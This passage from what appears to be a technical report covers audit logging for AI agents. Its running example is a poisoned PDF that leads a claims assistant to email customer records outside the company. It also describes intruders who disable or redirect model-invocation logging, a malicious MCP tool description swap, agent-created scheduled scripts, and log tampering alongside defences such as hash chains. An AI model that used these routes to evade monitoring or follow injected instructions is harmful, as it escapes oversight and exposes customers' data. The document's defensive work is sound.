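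A reasonable compromise is to keep metadata for everything and add email recipients and the text of database queries, which are short and informative. The company can store full prompts and answers under tighter access controls, since they contain customers' private data. OWASP's *Lack of Audit and Telemetry* (2025), entry MCP08 in its list of MCP risks, treats broadly suppressing logs for privacy reasons as a warning sign and recommends masking the sensitive parts instead.

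Storage is rarely a good reason to skip content logging. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, each with 20 KB of text and metadata. That makes 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. If collecting and indexing the logs costs 50 cents per gigabyte, the company pays a dollar a day, plus the cost of storing them.

Agents can make the total much larger, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model. Suppose a request takes ten model calls, and each adds 5 KB of new text. The calls contain 5, 10, 15, up to 50 KB, which adds up to 275 KB, though only 50 KB is new. At 100,000 requests a day, logging every call in full would take 27.5 GB a day. Storing each message once, and listing in each call's record the messages it included, would take a little over 5 GB.

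### A minimum record

Twelve fields cover most of what an investigator would need to know about a tool call. The table below shows their values for the email that carried the 200 customer records to the outside address, assuming the records come to about 400 KB of text.

The table also compares the fields with two published lists. The first, OWASP's MCP08 entry, lists seven essential fields. The second comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records software produces about its own operation, which calls each timed operation a *span*. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a record of a model call should contain.

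| Field | Record of the email | In OWASP's seven? | In OpenTelemetry's model-call record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:10:15 | Yes | Yes, as the span's start and end |
| User | clerk-0381 | "If applicable" | No |
| Agent | claims-assistant | Yes | No |
| Session | s-7741 | Yes | Yes, when available |
| Model and prompt version | Model name and release, system prompt 12 | No | Model name, with the prompt's text optional |
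| Tool | send_email, mail server, definition hash 9c1f | Name only | Only in optional text |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject, hash of the body | Yes | Only in optional text |
| Data objects touched | 200 customer identifiers, 5 passage identifiers | No | No |
| Result size | 400 KB sent | Summary of the response | Token counts |
| Destination | intake@example.net | Only if it is in the arguments | Address of the model's server |
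| Permission decision | Allowed, no rule on recipients | No | No |
| Error | None | No | Yes, if the call fails |

The destination field repeats the recipient from the arguments because tools name their arguments differently. An email tool may call the recipient "to" and a web tool may call it "url". With a common field, an analyst can search for an unfamiliar destination across every tool at once.

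Both published lists lack a field for data objects, which the company would use to decide whom to warn. The harness can fill in this field only approximately, because it can track which records the model has read but not which of them the model used in an email. The log entry for the email to the loss adjuster, sent three seconds earlier, would list the same 200 customers, because the database query ran before either email. That email's small size and familiar destination would indicate that it was probably harmless.

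The permission field should name the rule or person that allowed the action, and the harness should record refusals too. If the company had limited the assistant to approved recipients, a refused email would have been the first sign of the poisoned PDF. Zhang and colleagues would also look for users with few privileges whose requests trigger powerful tools, and count how often high-impact actions go ahead without a recorded approval.

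The log should record a hash of each tool's description as well as its name, because a supplier can change what a tool does without renaming it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers added a malicious MCP server to an assistant connected to WhatsApp. The server gave a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, and the assistant then exposed the user's messages. A hash of the description would have revealed the switch, even though the tool's name stayed the same. The NSA also warns that assistants can confuse tools with similar names from different sources, so the log should identify the server too.

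The prompt version identifies the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company gives the model. The developers might rewrite it on Wednesday, before anyone investigates Tuesday's theft. Without the version number, an investigator could test the PDF with the new prompt, see the model ignore the PDF, and wrongly conclude that the file was harmless.

OpenTelemetry's model-call record helps engineers track how fast and how expensive their models are. The only fields required in every case are the names of the operation and the provider. The text of prompts and answers is not recorded unless someone opts in, and OpenTelemetry's convention warns that it is likely to contain personal data. The convention also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large. A company that accepts the defaults will therefore have good cost records but little evidence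 of data theft.

Other parts of the standard fill some of these gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* links to separate conventions for MCP and for Amazon Bedrock. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the standard added details of tool calls in version 1.38, MCP in 1.39 and document retrieval in 1.40. Developers can also add their own fields, such as the clerk's identifier.

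These conventions can still change. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reports that they are labelled "Development". Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a saved search for the old name would miss new-format records without producing an error. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep using its old format by default, so one company may have records in both formats. Storing the format's version number in each record, as OWASP recommends, lets analysts search for both names.

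Greptime also says that OpenTelemetry used to record each message as its own event, but long conversations produced so many small events that they were hard to search and connect. Recording the whole conversation with each call is easier to read but brings back the repeated text that made the agent's log more than five times larger.

### What products record by default

Amazon Bedrock can store the full text of model requests and responses. This *invocation logging* is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. In AWS's *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, Bhatnagar calls collecting these logs a best practice. The setting applies to one account in one geographical region, so a company with two accounts, each used in three regions, has six settings to check.

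Even when switched on, AWS invocation logging captures only calls that go through an entry point called bedrock-runtime. Another entry point, bedrock-mantle, accepts some of the same kinds of request, so a developer who moves the assistant there for ordinary engineering reasons could end its content log without changing any logging settings.

An AWS log entry holds at most 100 KB of request text and 100 KB of response text, and anything longer goes into a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage service. The 200 customer records come to about 400 KB, so the text most relevant to the theft would be in one of those files. A company that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, must also specify an S3 location for these files. A test with a short question would not reveal that this location was missing.

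Bedrock's log also identifies the caller by its AWS role, so if the harness uses one role for everyone, the role doesn't show which clerk made a request. The harness can attach the clerk's identifier as a tag, but this is the only field in the entry that AWS does not fill in itself. The log is therefore a useful second record of the time, the model and the amount of text, but it depends on the harness for the clerk's identity.

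Microsoft 365 Copilot has nearly the opposite default. Once a company enables auditing, Microsoft automatically adds Copilot records to Purview, its compliance software. Each record shows who used Copilot, when they used it, and which files, emails and other resources it read. For each resource, the record can include its sensitivity label, whether the access succeeded, and any policy that blocked or restricted it. The record can also flag a resource in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection.

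The entry for each message has an identifier, a marker showing whether it is a prompt or a response, and a flag for attempts to get round the model's safety rules. It has no field for the message's text, and Microsoft lists the size field as unused. In a case like EchoLeak, these records could list the outsider's email and the confidential file, but not the image address that carried the data out. An investigator would have to look for the text elsewhere, and the prompt-injection flag would help only if Microsoft's detector had recognised the email as an attack.

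These records are also only useful if Copilot writes them, and it has sometimes failed to. Purview records users' interactions with other companies' AI applications only if the customer enables pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. Without that billing, a company could have good records of Copilot use but none for a rival assistant that its staff use just as often.

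MCP has no such default, because its specification gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves the requirements to whoever builds each product. The NSA found that many implementations log nothing or record only minimal operational metadata, so a buyer should not assume that an MCP server keeps useful logs. The NSA does not say how many implementations it examined, so we can't tell from its finding how common the problem is.

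The NSA asks for a record of every tool and model call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The identities may be hard to obtain because MCP does not require a server to connect a session to a particular person, and many implementations have no login. In that case the server can record a query for 200 customers but not who made it. The NSA also recommends scanning the company's network for MCP servers that nobody approved, since their logs, if they exist, are unlikely to reach the security team.

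Broader government advice is less specific about individual fields. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its summary recommends continuous monitoring, strong identity management, limits on agents' access and regular security assessments. Identity management may matter most for logging, because if five agents share one account, the agent field in their records doesn't show which one acted.

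### Intruders who check the logging first

In 2024, security companies investigated a series of thefts in which attackers used stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense, which the security company Sysdig calls *LLMjacking*. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimates that this costs a victim over $46,000 a day for an older Claude model and two to three times as much for a newer one.

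Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes several such cases among the security company's clients. None of the affected clients had Bedrock's invocation logging switched on, so Permiso could not find out what the intruders used the models for. In June 2024 it set up a *honeypot*, an account meant to attract intruders, and switched the logging on. It then left an access key in a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

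Intruders tried the key within minutes. Over the next six weeks, they sent the honeypot nine kinds of Bedrock request, including one for the current logging settings. Over two days in August, they made more than 75,000 successful model calls. The stored text showed that someone was running a sexual role-play chat service on the stolen access. Metadata alone would have shown the number of calls and which models were used, but not the service. AWS blocked the misuse about 42 days after the first malicious use of the key and about 35 hours after the call volume rose into the thousands.

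Sysdig and Permiso both found intruders who checked whether logging was on before they used a model. Sysdig saw some avoid stolen credentials when it was. Permiso found that a popular program for sharing access to models checks by default and rejects any key with prompt logging enabled. This supports the earlier objection that attackers may choose unmonitored targets. It also means that honeypots with logging on overrepresent careless intruders, because careful ones leave before sending a prompt.

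Logging did not always drive intruders away. Sysdig later saw attackers delete the logging configuration, which stopped Bedrock from storing prompts and responses. CloudTrail, a separate AWS log of account actions, recorded the deletion and continued to record model calls, including the model's name but not the text of prompts or responses. These intruders wanted computing power, but someone stealing customer records could delete the configuration with the same permission to keep prompts containing those records out of the log.

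Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* checks CloudTrail every five minutes and raises an alert when anyone deletes or overwrites the logging configuration. Overwriting matters because an intruder could redirect the logs to a place the company does not monitor while logging still appears to be on. If the new location belongs to the intruder, they can steal the data in the logs, and Elastic advises treating anything sent there as exposed.

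Legitimate changes, such as a move to a new storage location, will also trigger the rule. Elastic suggests checking the alert against approved change requests. Exempting administrators to reduce these false alarms would be a mistake, because the rule needs to catch attackers using a stolen administrator's key.

An alert arrives only after logging has stopped. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 requests in three hours, or about 340 a minute. At that rate, an intruder could make about 1,700 unlogged requests between two runs of Elastic's rule, and more while an analyst reads the alert. The company should therefore also restrict who can switch logging off. The assistant needs permission to call models but has no reason to change the logging settings. Elastic recommends limiting permission to delete or overwrite these settings to a few administrative roles. An intruder who steals the assistant's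 credentials could then run models at the company's expense but could not switch off logging.

A further restriction is needed to stop insiders from misusing their access. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a developer switches off logging for a test session and uses the agent to extract pricing data. This would look like routine testing to a colleague. OWASP recommends requiring two people's approval to delete logs or change how long the company keeps them, and the company could apply the same rule to switching logging off. A time limit would also help, so that logging comes back on after a test even if the developer forgets.

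New features can cause logging gaps even when nobody changes a setting. When AWS introduced Converse, another way to call models, Sysdig saw attackers use it within 30 days. CloudTrail records these calls as "Converse" instead of the older "InvokeModel", so an alert that looks only for the older name would miss them. The company should send a test request through each new type of call and check that it is logged and triggers the alert.

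Permissions offer little protection against an intruder who takes over the whole AWS account. AWS delivers invocation logs only to a destination in the same account and region, so the intruder may be able to delete the stored logs as well as the logging setting. To protect the logs, the company has to copy them promptly to another account with different administrators.

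## Linking the records of one action across systems

The insurance company could turn on every log discussed so far and still miss the theft. On Tuesday afternoon, the database recorded a permitted query, the mail server recorded two permitted emails, and the search component recorded a passage from a claimant's PDF. These records look suspicious only to someone who knows they belong to the same request.

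### One identifier on every record

The harness can link the records by creating a *trace identifier* when the clerk's question arrives and sending it with every call, so that each system can copy it into its own log. The record of each operation, or span, also includes the operation's own identifier and that of its *parent*, the operation that started it. The harness has to send the clerk's identity with every call too, because otherwise the database can identify only the company's shared account.

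The table shows the records of the theft with these fields filled in. All six records also contain the trace identifier 7f3a and the user clerk-0381.

| Time | System | Content of the record | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:00 | Harness | Question about policy 20417 | 01 | None |
| 14:10:02 | Search component | Five passages, one from a claimant's PDF | 02 | 01 |
| 14:10:05 | MCP server | Customer lookup, allowed | 03 | 01 |
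| 14:10:05 | Database | Query from the shared account, 200 rows | 04 | 03 |
| 14:10:12 | Mail server | Email to the loss adjuster | 05 | 01 |
| 14:10:15 | Mail server | 400 KB email to intake@example.net | 06 | 01 |

An investigator who notices the unfamiliar address in the last row can search for 7f3a and find the PDF in the second row. The parent identifiers show that the database query came from the MCP server's customer lookup, which came from the clerk's request. They don't show which of the five passages caused the model's behavior, so the investigator still has to read them.

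The link breaks if any system fails to pass the identifiers on. By convention, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts them in a part of each call named "_meta", under fixed names taken from web standards. Support is uneven. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, warns that the two ends of an MCP connection produce separate traces unless developers pass the identifiers across. According to the toolkit Strands Agents, version 2 of the official MCP package passes them on automatically, while version 1 needs patches on the server. The protocol's Ruby library delivers the identifiers unchanged, but developers have to connect them to their tracing software, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

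Even a small difference in naming can break the link. Cole's proposal for a similar protocol between agents and the programs that use them gives the example of one side writing "traceparent" where the other expects "otel.traceparent". As with OpenTelemetry's renamed field, nobody would see an error. Some systems also have no place for an outside identifier, but the harness can instead record the identifier they assign, such as the mail server's message number.

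### Why matching by time fails

Without shared identifiers, investigators usually have to match records by time. If the 100,000 daily requests assumed earlier are spread evenly over ten working hours and each lasts 18 seconds, about 50 are in progress at any moment. A query from the shared account could belong to any of them. Narrowing the time window helps only up to a point, because clocks on different machines are not exactly in sync and some tools respond slowly.

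Retries make records harder to match. Suppose the harness asks the mail server to send an email, gets no reply for five seconds and tries again. Its log holds two attempts, but the server may have sent one message or two. If another clerk's assistant sent a similar email in between, an investigator could easily attribute that email to the wrong person.

Accepting a match only when there is a single candidate avoids some false links, but it can still produce one if the true process is missing from the records. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a program that compares the commands in an agent's log with the processes (running programs) that the operating system recorded. It links a command to a process only if exactly one fits within a window of at most three seconds. When several processes fitted, the program made no link, whereas a version that always chose the nearest one made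 false links. But when Wong and Chen deleted the true process from the records and left one similar process, the program linked the command to the wrong process.

Wong and Chen built these event sequences for the test, so the result doesn't show how often such errors happen. It does show that a missing record of one clerk's request can hide the culprit and also make another clerk look like the only possible suspect.

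### When an agent delegates work

Trace identifiers work best when one request produces one connected chain of calls. But agents often run searches in parallel, retry failed steps and hand parts of a job to other agents, each of which may start a new trace. Mishra and Sharad (2026) therefore argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that logs need a separate record of authority. They use *delegation* to mean a user's permission for an agent to carry out a job, however many traces the job produces.

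Suppose that at 14:00 a clerk asks the assistant to summarise water-damage claims and, as a separate job, to send a list of 200 policyholders to the company's printer for a mailing. Both jobs use the same database account and mail server. The mailing requires reading 200 customer records, but reading them for the summary would be a sign of theft.

If the logs hold six tool calls from that hour, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them between the two jobs. Unless some field depends on the job, the logs would be identical under all 64, so no analysis of them could recover the right division. Mishra and Sharad prove this in general for logs that don't encode delegation. In practice, the text of an email may make it obvious which job the email belonged to, but an analyst then has to read and interpret the text.

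Their remedy is a gateway, a program between the agents and their tools that adds a delegation identifier to the record of every call. When an agent hands work to another agent, the new delegation's record lists the old one as its parent. An investigator can find everything done under the mailing job, including the work of any agents it started. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into common verbs such as "read" and "share", so one search covers every tool. It issues the identifiers itself and ties them to a logged-in user, so that an attacker who controls an agent can't write in the identifier of a harmless job.

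The proposal also covers missing information. If a call reaches the gateway without a delegation, the gateway records it as "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field blank. Some tools may not go through the gateway, so the company keeps a list of its tools and treats activity in the uncovered ones as unknown. An investigator would then know that the record of the mailing job covers, for example, the database and email but not the file-sharing service. If there are no records for a tool that should use the gateway, it may be that nobody used the tool or, unless the network blocks every other route, that someone bypassed the gateway.

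Mishra and Sharad tested their idea on simulated work by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Jobs with parallel searches broke into a median of 35 unconnected pieces, and grouping the records by trace recovered a median of 6% of a job's events. For jobs with many retries, the medians were 55 pieces and 4%. When agents delegated to other agents, trace grouping recovered a median of 100%, but only because the simulation happened to give each of those jobs one connected trace.

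Grouping by time looked better, with a median recovery of 100% in all three kinds of work. But full recovery doesn't show that a method groups records correctly, because putting the whole day's records into one group would also recover every event of every job. The paper doesn't report how many wrong events each method included. It does count how many different groupings fit the same records, but its text and results table attribute one of the main figures, 10,856, to different methods.

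The gateway gets a perfect score for the calls it covers because the researchers used its own identifiers as the correct answers. The experiment therefore measures how badly the alternatives do, but provides little evidence of how reliably a real gateway would label calls. In a small deployment with about 70,000 events, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each record, and the gateway delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. These fields let a company search by job, and at a million tool calls a day they would add only 247 MB of storage a day.

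### Actions that continue outside the harness

Suppose the claims assistant can write programs, and the instructions in the PDF lead it to save a script that runs every night as a scheduled job. On Tuesday, the harness records that the assistant saved a file. At 02:00 on Wednesday, the operating system's scheduler starts the script without involving the harness. The script has no trace identifier, and the database records its query as another permitted one.

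The harness can also miss programs that start and finish within a single tool call. A monitor that takes periodic snapshots of running programs won't reliably fill this gap. Wong and Chen started processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. Snapshots every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and snapshots every 500 milliseconds caught none. This monitoring also increased running times by 62% to 409%, depending on the task.

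Observing these events from the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, is more reliable because programs have to go through it to start another program, open a file or make a network connection. On Linux, the eBPF facility can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel whenever one of these events occurs, so detecting a short-lived process doesn't depend on taking a snapshot while it is running.

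*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to link a model's answers to the actions that follow on the machine. It reads the model's decrypted traffic inside the agent's own encryption library and records the programs, files and connections that follow. It links an action to an answer if the action came from the agent or one of its descendants, followed the answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or used a file name, address or command from the answer. A second language model then reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

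In the one attack that Zheng and colleagues tested, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. One success shows that the method can work but doesn't establish a detection rate, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate. AgentSight would also be hard to use on the nightly script, because the scheduler is not a descendant process of the agent and starts the script hours after the model's answer.

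### Labels that travel with files

A tracer can follow the nightly script by attaching a label to everything the agent touches:

1. Tuesday, 14:10:03. The harness sends a prompt to the model. The tracer recognises the prompt and gives the harness's process a new label, 88.
2. Tuesday, 14:10:06. The harness starts a program for the model, and the new process inherits label 88.
3. Tuesday, 14:10:07. The program saves the script. The tracer attaches label 88 to the file, and the program ends.
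4. Wednesday, 02:00:00. The scheduler starts the script. The tracer copies label 88 from the file to the new process.
5. Wednesday, 02:00:01. The script connects to the database and then to an outside address. The tracer records both connections under label 88.

An investigator who finds Wednesday's connection can now follow label 88 back to Tuesday's prompt. The label shows that the script came from that prompt, but it doesn't prove which data the script sent.

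In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a tracer for the middle of this sequence. A process passes its label to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a file passes its label to any process that reads it. When a process ends, it also passes its label back to its parent. In general, when an event carries information from A to B, B is labelled afterwards if either A or B was labelled before. A label can therefore spread to new items, but contact with unlabelled ones never removes it.

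In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 of their runs on each of two processor types. Langfuse's trace of the same work covered only the agent's own software. The researchers had designed the chain in advance, so the test shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure mistakes in ordinary use.

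Agent-Warden does not record prompts or network destinations, so it couldn't identify the clerk's request or the address that received the data. It can also link too much, because a parent process receives its child's label even if it never uses the child's output. File labels exist only in the machine's memory. A memory shortage can erase them, and a restart will, so a restart at midnight would cut the link between the script and the agent.

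*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole sequence from the prompt to the connection. Each new prompt gets its own label. If an agent has already read a file from an earlier session, AgentLoupe records a link between the old label and the new one instead of merging the two histories. Merging them could eventually connect every request to every other through one widely read file.

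Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, a scheduled job opened a connection long after the agent had created the job, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original prompt. In the other, an agent saved a malicious instruction in a file, and an agent in a later session read it and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. They explain why AgentSight's design would cause it to miss both links, but leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

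They also have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones. False links could be a serious problem in a busy office. A backup program that opens the labelled script takes on the label and may pass it to every file it writes afterwards. The company can exempt the backup program or make labels expire, but either choice may also remove links that an investigator needs.

All three tracers slowed their test tasks modestly: AgentSight by 0.4% to 4.9%, Agent-Warden by 0.2% to 3.5% on average, and AgentLoupe by 4.5% to 8.0%. The teams used different machines and tasks, so the ranges can't be used to rank the tools. The more important limit is that kernel tracing covers only the machine it runs on, so the company still needs trace identifiers to follow a request to a remote MCP server.

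### What summaries, memory and rollbacks erase

An agent can also lose track of where its information came from while working within a single harness. During a long job, the harness may replace old messages with a summary to save space, merge saved notes, or return the agent to an earlier point after an error. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call these steps *state transfers* and argue that each needs its own record.

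Suppose the clerk tells the assistant to email nobody except the loss adjuster, and a later summary omits this. An investigator who reads only the prompt that followed would conclude that the clerk had set no limit. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

When a model's memory system merges notes, it can make an outsider's request look official. For example, "A claimant's letter asks for copies to go to the audit address" may become "Send copies to the audit address". One study found this kind of change in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

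The server that runs a model may keep a *KV cache*, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. If the harness rolls back a step by deleting it from the conversation, but the server keeps those calculations, the deleted text can still affect the model. According to a third study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Even a content log that held every word of the final request would omit the deleted text that influenced the decision.

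Shah and Kathrotia propose records for eight kinds of transfer, including incoming documents, summaries, changes to memory, tool calls, rollbacks and delegation. Each record identifies the input and output text, labels their source and sensitivity, and lists any approvals and check results. After a rollback, the record also shows which saved state the harness restored and which KV cache the server used, or notes that the provider doesn't reveal this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that few existing formats combine records of document searches, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems.

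Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 120 normal runs and 120 with deliberate faults, such as a forged source, a lost constraint or an incomplete rollback.

| Records used | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
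| State transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between pieces of text mattered most for identifying faulty steps. When the researchers removed them from the full records, the share of faulty steps correctly identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. When a summary lost a constraint through rewording, the model-based checks caught the loss, but a simple comparison of names and numbers missed it.

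The large gap between the methods partly reflects the choice of faults. Shah and Kathrotia designed their records around a list of known failures and tested them on failures from that list, so the 98.3% result doesn't predict how well the records would reveal an unfamiliar one. They also ran the test under controlled conditions and left live systems to future work. Writing a record and running the simple checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer, but this excludes the extra model calls that the model-based checks need.

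A company can add these records in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with tool calls and approvals, then labelling incoming text, and leaving summaries, merged notes and rollbacks until later. Labels on incoming text would be especially useful against the poisoned PDF, because they would mark any note the assistant made from it as coming from a claimant.

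## Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

A shared identifier can link only the records that exist. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and used it in an answer without the file appearing in the audit log. Korman, who worked for the security training company Pistachio, was trying to produce log entries to test a product. He describes the flaw in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The flaw could affect any file, and it could happen by chance or an employee could cause it on purpose.

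Korman calls the log empty. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a narrower problem, that Copilot's audit event left out the file's name. If that is right, an investigator could still see that an employee used Copilot at 14:10, but not that the answer came from a salary file.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Microsoft declined to give the flaw a CVE number because customers would receive the fix automatically. On 14 August, Korman says, Microsoft told him on a call that it had no plans to disclose the problem.

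Microsoft's position is known mainly through Korman's account of their exchanges. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only his post, so it doesn't independently confirm his account. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. A flaw rated "important" falls below that threshold. Korman accepts that the refusal fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

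Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the software but not for the logs it had already produced, because customers needed to stop relying on old entries to show that nobody had read a file. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, had described the same problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so the gap may have lasted a year or more. A file's name in a log from before 18 August 2025 is still evidence that Copilot read the file, but a missing name is not evidence that the file went unread. Customers who never heard of the flaw have no reason to read their old logs this way.

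### Missing, false and altered records

Copilot failed to record an event. A log can also mislead because a program wrote a false entry, or because somebody later changed or deleted a true one. These failures need different checks, as the poisoned PDF shows.

| Failure | Example | Would a hash chain reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event never recorded | The harness writes no entry for the email to the outside address | No | The mail server's own record |
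| A false record | The harness writes that the database returned 3 rows, when it returned 200 | No | The database's own record |
| A true record later changed or deleted | On Wednesday, an intruder changes 200 to 3 in the harness's log | Yes, unless the intruder can rebuild the chain | A copy that the intruder cannot change |

### How a hash chain works

A *hash chain* gives each record a hash that depends on all the records before it. If eᵢ is record number i and H is a hash function, then

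hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

where || means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. The log stores each hash beside its record. The table shows a chain of three records from the theft, with invented four-character hashes in place of the much longer real ones.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash if record 1 said "3 rows" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Database returns 200 rows | 5b21 | e83a |
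| 2. Email to the loss adjuster | c07e | 2f6c |
| 3. Email to intake@example.net | 91d4 | 70b9 |

If an intruder changes "200" to "3" in record 1 and leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the first hash gets e83a instead of the logged 5b21 and knows that something has changed. If the intruder replaces 5b21 with e83a, the check fails at record 2 instead, because c07e depends on the old value. Deleting record 2 makes the check fail at record 3.

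But H is a public function, so an intruder who controls the whole log can replace all three hashes with those in the right-hand column. The new chain passes every check that the old one did. The intruder can also delete record 3 and leave a valid chain of two records. To detect either change, someone has to know from another source that the last hash was 91d4.

### Stopping an intruder from rebuilding the chain

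One defence is a *message authentication code* (MAC), a kind of hash that only someone with a secret key can compute. If the harness kept one fixed key, an intruder who took over its machine would get the key along with the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) therefore describes a log whose key changes as the log grows.

In a simplified version, the harness uses key k₁ to compute a code for record 1, then computes k₂ = H(k₁) and erases k₁. It replaces the key this way after every record. A separate machine keeps a copy of k₁, so it can derive every later key and check the whole log. An intruder who breaks in after record 3 finds only k₄. They can compute k₅, but they can't run H backwards to recover k₁, so they can't produce a valid code for an altered record 1. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined this protection for records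 written before a break-in and called it *forward integrity*.

Forward integrity does not protect records written after the intruder obtains the current key. With k₄, the intruder can write any record 4 they like, and it will pass verification. They can also delete records 2 and 3 and end the log at record 1, which looks the same as a harness crash after record 1 unless another system has kept a count of the records.

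Outside *anchoring* detects both rebuilt and shortened logs. The company regularly sends the latest hash, for example every minute, to an account with different administrators or to an independent timestamping service. If the anchored hash is 91d4, a rebuilt chain that ends in 70b9 fails the check. The intruder can still alter whatever the harness has written since the last anchor. With 100,000 requests in a ten-hour day and an anchor every minute, that is up to about 167 requests.

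An anchor can prove that a record has changed, but it can't restore the original. *Write-once storage* preserves the original by blocking changes and deletion until a set date, though neither measure can correct a record that was false when it was written. The storage protects only records that reach it before an intruder can alter them, so the harness should send records continuously rather than in a nightly batch.

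### Tests of chained logs for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measures what each of these layers adds. Its recorder chains an agent's actions, groups them into batches of 100, and anchors one hash per batch on a public blockchain. The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

| Change to the log | Detected with a chain | With a chain and batches | With outside anchors too |
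|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No test produced a false alarm. The plain chain missed changes to the last record because each record in this design stores the hash of the one before it, so no hash in the chain covers the last. The batch hashes caught those changes.

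The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to a competent intruder, who could rebuild the chain to produce a different version of the log with valid hashes. A chain alone can't detect a full rebuild, so the 90% figures must come from changes that left the later hashes unchanged. Each percentage is based on ten positions in a single run, so the table confirms how the method works but can't be used to estimate how often it would catch real intruders.

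The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. They think an internal audit needs only a hash chain and write-once storage, and that a public blockchain is worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The insurance company could therefore investigate its own incidents without a public blockchain.

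Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for completeness. It can show that a whole batch of records has disappeared, because each batch's hash depends on the previous one. The log alone can't reveal actions that bypass the recorder or records that someone suppresses before they enter a batch.

Li (2026), in *OpenClaw PRISM*, uses similar methods in a security layer for OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. PRISM chains its audit records, protects them with message authentication codes (MACs), and anchors them periodically. On a synthetic log of 200 records, 95% of checks finished within 4.7 milliseconds, or within 8.8 milliseconds when the anchors were included. Li reports no rate for detecting tampering and leaves that measurement to a fuller evaluation.

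PRISM also assumes that no intruder has full control of the machine. Changing keys and outside anchors are meant for cases where an intruder does. PRISM's rules stay in force when part of the audit system fails. This keeps the agent under control during an outage, but it also means that operators can't tell from a working agent whether the log is working.

### False records with valid hashes

In the poisoned PDF case, the attacker never touches the harness, so its log should be accurate. The harder cases are an intruder who has taken over the harness, a developer who has altered it, and a harness with an ordinary bug. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an outsider could detect a bad record written by such a harness.

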